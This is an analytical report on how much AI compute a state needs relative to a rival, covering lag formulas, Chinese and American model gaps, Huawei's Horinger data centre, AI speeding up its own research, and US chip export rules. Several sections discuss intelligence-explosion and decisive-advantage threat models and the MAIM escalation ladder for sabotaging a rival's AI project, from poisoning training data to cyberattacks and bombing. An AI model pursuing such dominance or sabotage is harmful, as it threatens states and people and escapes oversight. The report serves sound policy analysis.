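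Faster growth shortens the follower's lag but does not change the ratio. If the follower stays at 60 percent, the leader always has 1.67 times as much compute, whether the follower needs four months or fifteen to reach the leader's present level. A short lag is reassuring to the follower if the leader needs a long time to turn a new model into weapons or working software. It is less reassuring if the leader can use the model at once, because more happens in each month when growth is fast.

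If a cap stopped both sides' growth, g would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and the follower would never reach the leader's amount. A fleet held to 60 percent by treaty was in this position. A developer can compensate in a way that a navy couldn't, by using better algorithms to get more from the same chips. To make up for a 60 percent share, it would need algorithms 1.67 times as efficient as the leader's. For a 7 percent share, they would have to be about 14 times as efficient.

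Gundlach and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better algorithms multiplied the effect of a given amount of compute by 2.8 each year. At that rate, a developer under a cap would reach the leader's present performance in about six months with 60 percent of the leader's compute, or in 2.6 years with 7 percent. The leader would have improved too by then, unless its own algorithms had stopped getting better. A cap would probably also slow the search for better algorithms, since developers need compute to test them.

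Without a cap, if compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone, effective compute grows 7-fold a year. A follower with 60 percent of the leader's compute is then about three months behind, and one with 7 percent is about 16 months behind.

### How far behind the models are

Measured lags are shorter than these. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the formula gives a seven-month lag for a share of 59 percent. Chinese developers were therefore about as far behind as they would be if China had the Washington treaty's 60 percent ratio in compute, although its actual share was far smaller.

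Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have been closer still. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on the index with an estimated 9 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and took 5.8 × 10^24. It scored 148 against 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. The formula gives a longer lag for a 9 percent share, about two and a half years from compute alone or 15 months with better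 algorithms included.

Developers with little compute can save some of it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than discovering the same abilities independently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation and talented staff as ways for these developers to compete. Their disadvantage is large, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A country can also concentrate its chips on one important model, which its national share of compute doesn't show.

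But a developer can distil only an existing model that it can query. If the leader kept its best model to itself, the lag might grow towards the length that the difference in compute implies. Epoch AI's index would not show this longer lag, because it covers only models that somebody has tested. Distillation also does not increase the number of copies of a model that a state can run.

The gap between American and Chinese models varies a great deal with the task. Caixin Global (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that the top models from each country were 2.7 percent apart. In the British and American cyber tests of July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*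 (2026) describes one of the tests as measuring whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Such an attack takes many steps, so small errors should matter more than they do on a short question.

The latest figures are just as mixed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier closed American model within 93 days. On a different index, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. Kimi could be enough for a government that needed its models for general office work, but a government that needed to find flaws before an American attacker did would have reason to worry.

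### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The hardware gap is much wider than the gap in general capability. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held.

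Three of Horinger's four buildings suited to AI were running. Cottier and Bye estimate that they contain about 113,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (the range is 36,000 to 141,000). Most of the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times as much as an H100. Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or between 3 and 12 percent given the range of the estimate.

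Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is growth of only about 1.45-fold a year. At this pace Horinger would need about seven years to match Colossus 2's present size, while the formula gives 2.9 years for a follower with a 7 percent share whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The lag depends on the follower's own growth, so a country whose share is falling is further behind than its current share suggests.

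ChinaTalk estimates that Horinger, a single site, has only about 3 percent of China's compute. Comparing single sites matters most for training a very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and work best close together. A state can run finished models at many smaller sites.

Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve its products substantially by 2030 but probably not to catch up with Nvidia. China is expanding its production of the fast memory that AI chips need, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

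### Cheaper capabilities and a moving lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a follower can keep gaining capabilities without narrowing the leader's advantage. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of any given level of performance (the "access effect") and raise the performance that any given budget can buy (the "performance effect").

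The access effect can be very large. In 2017, training a program to classify photographs in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000. In 2021 it cost about $5, a fall of roughly three quarters each year. A state that needed only this ability could have avoided nearly all of the cost by waiting four years.

Suppose a new capability takes 1,000 units of compute at today's efficiency. The leader has a constant budget of 500 units, and the follower has a constant budget of 35, or 7 percent as much. If better chips and algorithms multiply the effect of both budgets by 3.9 each year, the leader gets the capability after about six months and the follower after two and a half years. By then the leader's budget is worth about 14,300 of today's units, and the leader may have found several more capabilities that the follower lacks.

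Leaders have also increased their spending faster than others, and they keep some of their best methods secret, so their lead can widen. Releasing a model publicly helps narrow the lead, because it gives followers a capability they could not afford to develop.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves performance on that task, and anyone can afford enough. But in direct competition, a small lead may still bring most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster firm can take the profit before others react.

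Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on compute only delay a rival on measures with a ceiling but can preserve a gap on measures without one. Controls that delayed a rival by two years would not stop it from running a tax office, but they might keep it permanently behind in finding new kinds of software flaws.

The delay still has value if the leader uses it. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover most dangerous capabilities first and suggest that they prepare defences before others catch up. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview let some organisations do this. Even after both sides reach a performance ceiling, the leader can run more copies of its model for defence.

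A lead in compute may not protect a country when attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. As the cost of such a capability falls, the country with the most compute could become less safe, even if no rival comes closer to matching its total.

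## The argument that relative compute shares matter without limit

A fixed amount of compute is enough only for tasks that stay the same. If compute also produces better AI, a state with more of it could keep widening its lead over a rival whose share never changes. No share below parity would then be safe in the long run. The US Navy's General Board held a similar view, believing that a nation must either advance or fall back.

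The argument has five premises:

- Compute buys AI research.
- AI research makes AI better.
- The gains compound, because better AI does more of the next round of research.
- Rivals do not share in the gains.
- A state with a large lead in AI can turn it into power over others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, come close to holding all five, though they treat the result as a danger. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working to design the next generation. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the first state to do it might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the compounding beyond AI to a "technology explosion" and then an "industrial explosion".

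The usual term for the last premise is "decisive strategic advantage," which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. A government might still worry about a one-in-three chance of being dominated.

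### Compute and ideas as limits on research

Researchers think of ways to improve a model, and compute lets them test which ones work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI.

By this formula, a developer with 60 percent of its rival's research compute and equal labour progresses 79 percent as fast. With 10 percent of the compute, it progresses 35 percent as fast. More labour can make up the difference, but the amount needed rises steeply as the compute share falls. To keep pace, a developer with 60 percent would need about 1.5 times its rival's labour, and one with 10 percent would need 6.6 times as much.

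*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important. Neither formula is based on an experiment that cut a lab's compute. If ideas and experiments can't replace each other as easily as the formulas assume, a developer with many researchers and few chips would do worse than these figures suggest.

As AI takes over research labour, compute runs both the experiments and the researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found tentative evidence that compute used for thinking can partly replace compute used for experiments. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it needed about 28 percent less experimental compute to reach the same result, though this saving was within the margin of error and the total cost rose by 53 percent.

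Good evidence therefore supports the premise that more compute produces more research, but a smaller share of compute slows research less than proportionally. A large gap in progress requires some form of compounding.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

The best evidence of compounding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it.

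The estimate of a doubling is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main result as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

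For overall progress to double, researchers' output has to rise by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Since labour is only about half of what research needs, its output has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly estimates that making labour four times as fast makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

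Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labour alone would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling labour and compute would make it four times as fast. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This would strengthen the premise that more compute speeds up research but weaken the premise that the gains compound by themselves.

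METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

TasteVal directly tests one part of the research process, deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The same coding agent ran the experiments they chose, on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

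At that rate, a developer whose chips ran at 60 percent of its rival's speed could make up the difference with a model about two months newer. A developer with 60 percent as many chips might not be able to do so, because TasteVal measured experiments run one after another, while leading developers run many at once.

In the same study, however, the models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a truly new component, although none of the human experts' did either. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient, but with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

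Models also do worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared how models and experienced researchers ranked pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human agreement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between work that is easy to check and open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Much of AI development is easy to check, because a developer can measure whether a change lowers a model's error. This may be why AI has already sped it up so much. But if later progress depends more on choosing new problems, the pace of the past year is a poor guide to the next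 few years.

### When a lead keeps growing

Better AI can do more research, but each discovery also leaves harder ones behind. Which effect is stronger determines whether a lead grows without limit. The following model is an illustration and does not come from any of these writers:

dA/dt = C^0.5 × A^p

A is the level of a side's AI, measured by how efficiently its algorithms use compute, and C is the side's research compute. The exponent of 0.5 is close to the one Tadepalli uses. The exponent p describes how the current level affects further progress. If p is 0, the help from better AI exactly cancels the growing difficulty of new discoveries. If p is 1, doubling the level doubles the rate of progress, so with constant compute the level grows by the same percentage each year.

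Suppose the follower always has a share s of the leader's compute and copies nothing. If p is below 1, dividing both sides of the equation by A^p and adding up over time shows that A^(1−p) ends up proportional to the square root of compute. The follower's level as a fraction of the leader's therefore approaches:

s^(0.5 / (1 − p))

With a 60 percent share and p at 0.8, the exponent is 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5, and 0.6^2.5 is 0.28.

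| p | Follower with 70 percent of the compute | With 60 percent | With 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| 1 | falls towards zero | falls towards zero | falls towards zero |

If p is below 1, a state with a constant share of compute stays at a constant level relative to the leader, and it could in principle decide whether that level is enough. If p is 1, even a follower with 99 percent of the leader's compute falls further and further behind, without limit.

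How fast a follower falls behind still matters. If p is 1, compute is constant, and the leader's level doubles every year, a follower's relative level halves about every four and a half years with 60 percent of the leader's compute, about every year and a half with 10 percent, and about every 200 years with 99 percent. The claim that no share is enough is about the long run, and a government might reasonably accept a halving that takes two centuries.

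If p is above 1, the leader's growth keeps speeding up even with a constant number of chips. This is called a software-only intelligence explosion. The formula then gives an infinite level on a definite date, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow growth before then.

The results also depend on the compute exponent of 0.5. If AI did all the research, more compute would provide both more researchers and more experiments, and the exponent would be closer to 1. With an exponent of 1, a follower with 60 percent of the leader's compute would end up at 0.36 of the leader's level instead of 0.60 when p is 0.5, and at 0.08 instead of 0.28 when p is 0.8. The boundary would still be at p = 1.

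Past progress gives a rough idea of p. The 2024 estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use is that algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, while compute grew about 2.5-fold. In the model, that much extra compute would have multiplied the growth rate of algorithms by 1.58 each year. If the rate stayed steady, harder discoveries must have cancelled the increase, which requires a p of about 0.55. The follower with 60 percent would then settle a little below 0.6.

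METR's assessment raises the possibility that p is now higher. Suppose the pace doubled over a year in which algorithms improved eightfold. If research compute grew fourfold that year, the square root of that growth would account for the whole doubling, and p would be exactly 1. If compute grew only 2.5-fold, p would be about 1.1, and if it grew sixfold, about 0.9. The disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over how much of the acceleration came from compute is therefore close to a disagreement over whether any constant share can be enough, which one year of progress at one company cannot settle.

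Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting tool. In the model, the chance that better experimental judgement alone would set off unlimited acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that a test on one chip represents research on many thousands.

A lower level in the model also reduces ability less than proportionally. A follower with 60 percent of the leader's chips and algorithms 0.28 times as efficient has about 17 percent of the leader's effective compute. By the later scaling law, an AI model it trained would have about 32 percent more reducible error than the leader's.

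### Copying and leaks

The model assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower can copy everything after a fixed delay, it can never be further behind than that delay, however little compute it has. The next table gives the lowest relative level it can fall to.

| Leader's level doubles every | Follower copies after 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.79 | 0.50 |
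| 6 months | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 months | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the leader doubled its level every year, copying with the same lag would keep a follower with almost no compute at 0.79 of the leader's level, slightly more than a 60 percent share achieves without copying when p is 0.

But copying protects the follower less as the leader speeds up. If p is above 1, the leader's doubling time keeps shrinking, so a follower that copies after a fixed delay falls to a smaller and smaller fraction of the leader's level.

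Anthropic evidently believes that other developers could use its methods. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions support the premise that rivals do not share in the gains, but they also suggest that a leak, a theft or an employee who changed jobs could help a rival a great deal.

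Writers disagree about how long secrecy can work. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that weapons had spread quickly to other capable states even before the digital era, and that AI will spread faster because software is easier to copy. The leader would then gain little lasting advantage. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the opposite view, that catching up will become slower and more expensive. AI's spread so far favours the first view, but it depended largely on models that companies released or sold access to.

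### From better AI to power over others

Bostrom thought that a decisive advantage depended on how the leader's lead over the next project compared with the length of the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A lead of a few months would be enough if the transition took days or weeks, but if it took many years, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

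Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue other states by cyberattack or with new kinds of drones, even though those states' nuclear deterrents still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome the deterrents. They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose rests partly on the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination.

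Other analysts think factors outside the laboratory would slow the leader down. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of that change, as clinical trials do for new drugs. Mazarr makes a similar argument about national power in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. He expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance gives one country an advantage in everything.

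These delays affect both sides, so they do not remove a lead by themselves. Suppose a state designs a new weapon two years before its rival, and each needs six years to produce it in quantity. The leader still has the weapon two years earlier. If the rival can produce it in only four years, both have it at the same time. The rival also gains if it can see the leader's preparations and use those six years to hide or protect its forces. Slow production therefore helps followers with strong industry or good intelligence much more than it helps other followers.

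The delays might also shrink if AI could design factories and direct robots, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose in their account of an industrial explosion. RAND's strategy for the United States lists whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage as one of five main uncertainties, and recommends keeping options open rather than betting on an answer, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*.

### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

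Even a very large lead in AI would not give one nuclear state control over another that could still destroy its cities. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, stop them in flight or prevent their launch. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work.

The standard for success would be extremely high. If the weaker state had 100 hidden missiles and the leader had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, five would survive on average, and the leader would have only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99 percent reliability that chance would rise to 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent to 90 percent.

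These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, whereas a single cyberattack that blocked every launch order could disable all the missiles at once. But the leader could not fully test such an attack in advance, and would risk its own cities if it misjudged.

A weaker state can also make the leader's task harder without matching its compute, by building more launchers, moving them more often or using decoys.

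Nuclear weapons protect a state less well against a rival that stops short of a nuclear attack. A government would find it hard to threaten a nuclear strike over lost export markets, or even over a cyberattack that shut down its ports for a week. A state could therefore have enough to survive and still lose much of its influence as its relative position in AI declined.

### Deterrence by sabotage

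Hendrycks and colleagues think states would act before a rival gained such an advantage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would not try to dominate others through AI because it would expect them to sabotage its project.

The possible methods escalate. Spies would first learn about the project. Insiders or hackers might then secretly damage the training data or the model. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. They estimate that building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. They conclude that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. *AI Governance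 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats a threat of sabotage as a possible default, and notes that states have often sabotaged each other's military projects.

If they are right, a small share of compute could be enough, because the weaker state would need only the means to disable a dangerous project. To stop one training run, it might have to disable only one site. But to bring the leader's compute down to its own level, a state with 60 percent as much would have to disable 40 percent of the leader's, and a state with 10 percent would have to disable 90 percent.

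Writing for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr repeats their main objections in his later essay. They do not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also see no clear point in a rival's progress at which an attack would be justified. They add that the threat might encourage a state to hurry if it could finish its project before the attack came.

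AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than METR's staff, who had Anthropic's cooperation and eleven weeks inside the company. Yet the staff's estimates of how much progress had sped up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July without the company saying so.

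Poor information makes mistakes likely. If a state had a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to gain control, it would have a 40 percent chance of making that mistake at least once in ten years. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so the impulse to sabotage would exist whether or not anyone adopted their strategy. They want to channel that impulse into something more stable, and the original proposal includes agreed escalation ladders, more openness about data centres and placing them far from cities. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM invents the danger, but it does not show that states could identify the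 right moment to act.

Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Each nuclear power could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, because it may be unable to afterwards. The weaker side loses little by waiting if p is below 1 or copying is quick. But if leads grow without limit, its position gets worse with each month it waits, as the Japanese navy believed about its ratio in 1941.

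The belief that leads grow without limit can therefore cause a war even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger in the expectation that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making a country's AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking.

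Mazarr reports that neither government seems to hold this belief now. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He proposes that the two countries watch each other's progress more closely, disperse and protect their data centres, and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also have to invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, but he gives no figure for how far behind that would be.

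## How chip rules and treaty proposals have set permitted amounts

American officials have set several limits on how much compute other countries may buy or rent, some as ratios and some as fixed amounts. Any of these limits could in principle reflect a view of how much compute is enough.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For years the United States tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in key technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that in advanced logic and memory chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

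The old policy had a threshold of two chip generations, or about four years if a generation lasts about two. Restrictions that lengthened the lead further added little. The policy also let competitors buy better chips each time American ones improved. Under the new policy, a longer lead is always better, so officials have no reason to stop adding restrictions until one would lose too many sales or cause too much conflict with allies.

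Sullivan's reason was that computing is a "force multiplier" that speeds up progress in many other fields, including weapons. That makes it hard to name one task for which a certain lead would be enough, but it does not show that each additional year of lead is worth as much as the last. He also wanted export controls to harm adversaries, as they had harmed Russia, and this aim has no natural stopping point either. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in Foreign Affairs that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China.

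### The Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, known as the Diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused licenses, and most other countries got a quota.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) limited where trusted cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could place their AI computing power. Each company could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and its allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United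 States and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

If every trusted American company had put 7 percent of its compute in Malaysia and kept only the required half at home, Malaysia would have had 14 percent as much of their compute as the United States did. That is also the top of the range for China's present ratio.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed a security agreement with Washington. A trusted company from outside the allied group could install up to 320,000 more in a country within two years, on top of that country's quota. The company's allowance started at about 40,000 chips and rose 2.8-fold a year, close to the recent growth of the world's compute, so it would have kept the company's share roughly constant. The 50,000-chip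 quota covered all of 2025 to 2027 and would have shrunk each year as a share of the world total. Officials planned to review the country quotas annually for later years.

The White House wanted to spread American technology while "keeping frontier training at home". The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) adds that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the 7 percent limit alone would not have kept training at home, because 70,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could do the estimated training computation for GPT-5 in about four weeks. A separate provision did more for the stated aim by barring trusted companies from training the most advanced closed models outside the allied countries without permission. Neither the fact sheet nor the regulatory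 text shows how officials arrived at 7, 25 or 50 percent.

The percentages never took effect in practice because in May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. A new rule formally repealed most of the old one on 19 November 2026.

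### Half of American purchases of one chip

The Trump administration set a different ratio in January 2026, when it agreed to review exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

Under the volume condition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the total processing performance (TPP) of a product exported to China and Macau may be no more than 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. TPP is a score based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it processes. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application.

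The condition therefore applies to each product separately and does not limit China to half of America's compute. Suppose American customers have bought a million H200s and two million newer chips, each 2.5 times as powerful. Together, these chips are equivalent to six million H200s. China could import 500,000 H200s under the condition, or about 8 percent as much compute. The limit on China's imports stops rising if Americans stop buying H200s, even if they keep buying newer chips. It also does not count the chips China makes, smuggles or rents abroad.

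According to the rule, the conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed American capabilities or supply, and that exports do not take factory capacity away from American customers. Exporters must also show that their sales will not delay American orders and that the chips are not for military users. A cap of 40 or 60 percent on each product could serve these aims about as well as the 50 percent cap, and the rule includes no calculation to support that figure. It also sets no date for reviewing it.

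The administration also had commercial motives. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain advanced chips with similar specifications, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The export rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test samples from every shipment, so chips made abroad must enter the country before they go to China.

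Few H200 chips have been shipped to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. However, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though more Chinese buyers had licences. Morrison Foerster does not list the 50 percent condition among the changes in the November rule, so the condition appears to remain in force in December 2026, but it has probably not yet limited anyone.

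### A fixed limit on rented compute

The November rule closes a gap left by the January condition. Since 2009 the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, and data centres already providing more than this amount have 90 days to get a licence.

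The rule's stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models. The threshold can be checked against this aim. The next table estimates how long different amounts of compute would take to train two existing models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. It assumes all the chips work together at 40 percent of their rated speed.

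| Limit | H100s | Time to train Kimi K2.5 | Time to train GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute that needs no licence, 2026 | 760 | 7 months | 7 years |
| Orders that needed no licence, Diffusion rule | 1,700 | 3 months | 3 years |
| Country quota, Diffusion rule | 50,000 | 3 days | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Trusted foreign company, Diffusion rule | 320,000 | 13 hours | 6 days |

The 2026 threshold fits its purpose better than the others. A company renting just under 760 chips would need seven years to train something like GPT-5, which would be badly out of date by then. But it could train a model like Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched GPT-5, in seven months. It might also rent from several unconnected data centres, though training across them would be harder. The threshold does not rise with the world's compute, so it will become stricter relative to what the leading companies use unless officials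 raise it.

### What China has said it needs

Japan told the other powers in 1921 that it wanted a 70 percent naval ratio, while Chinese officials have objected to the American chip limits without naming an amount that would be enough. In January 2025, China's commerce ministry responded to the Diffusion rule by accusing Washington of abusing export controls, and it promised to protect China's interests. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China favoured cooperation that benefited both countries.

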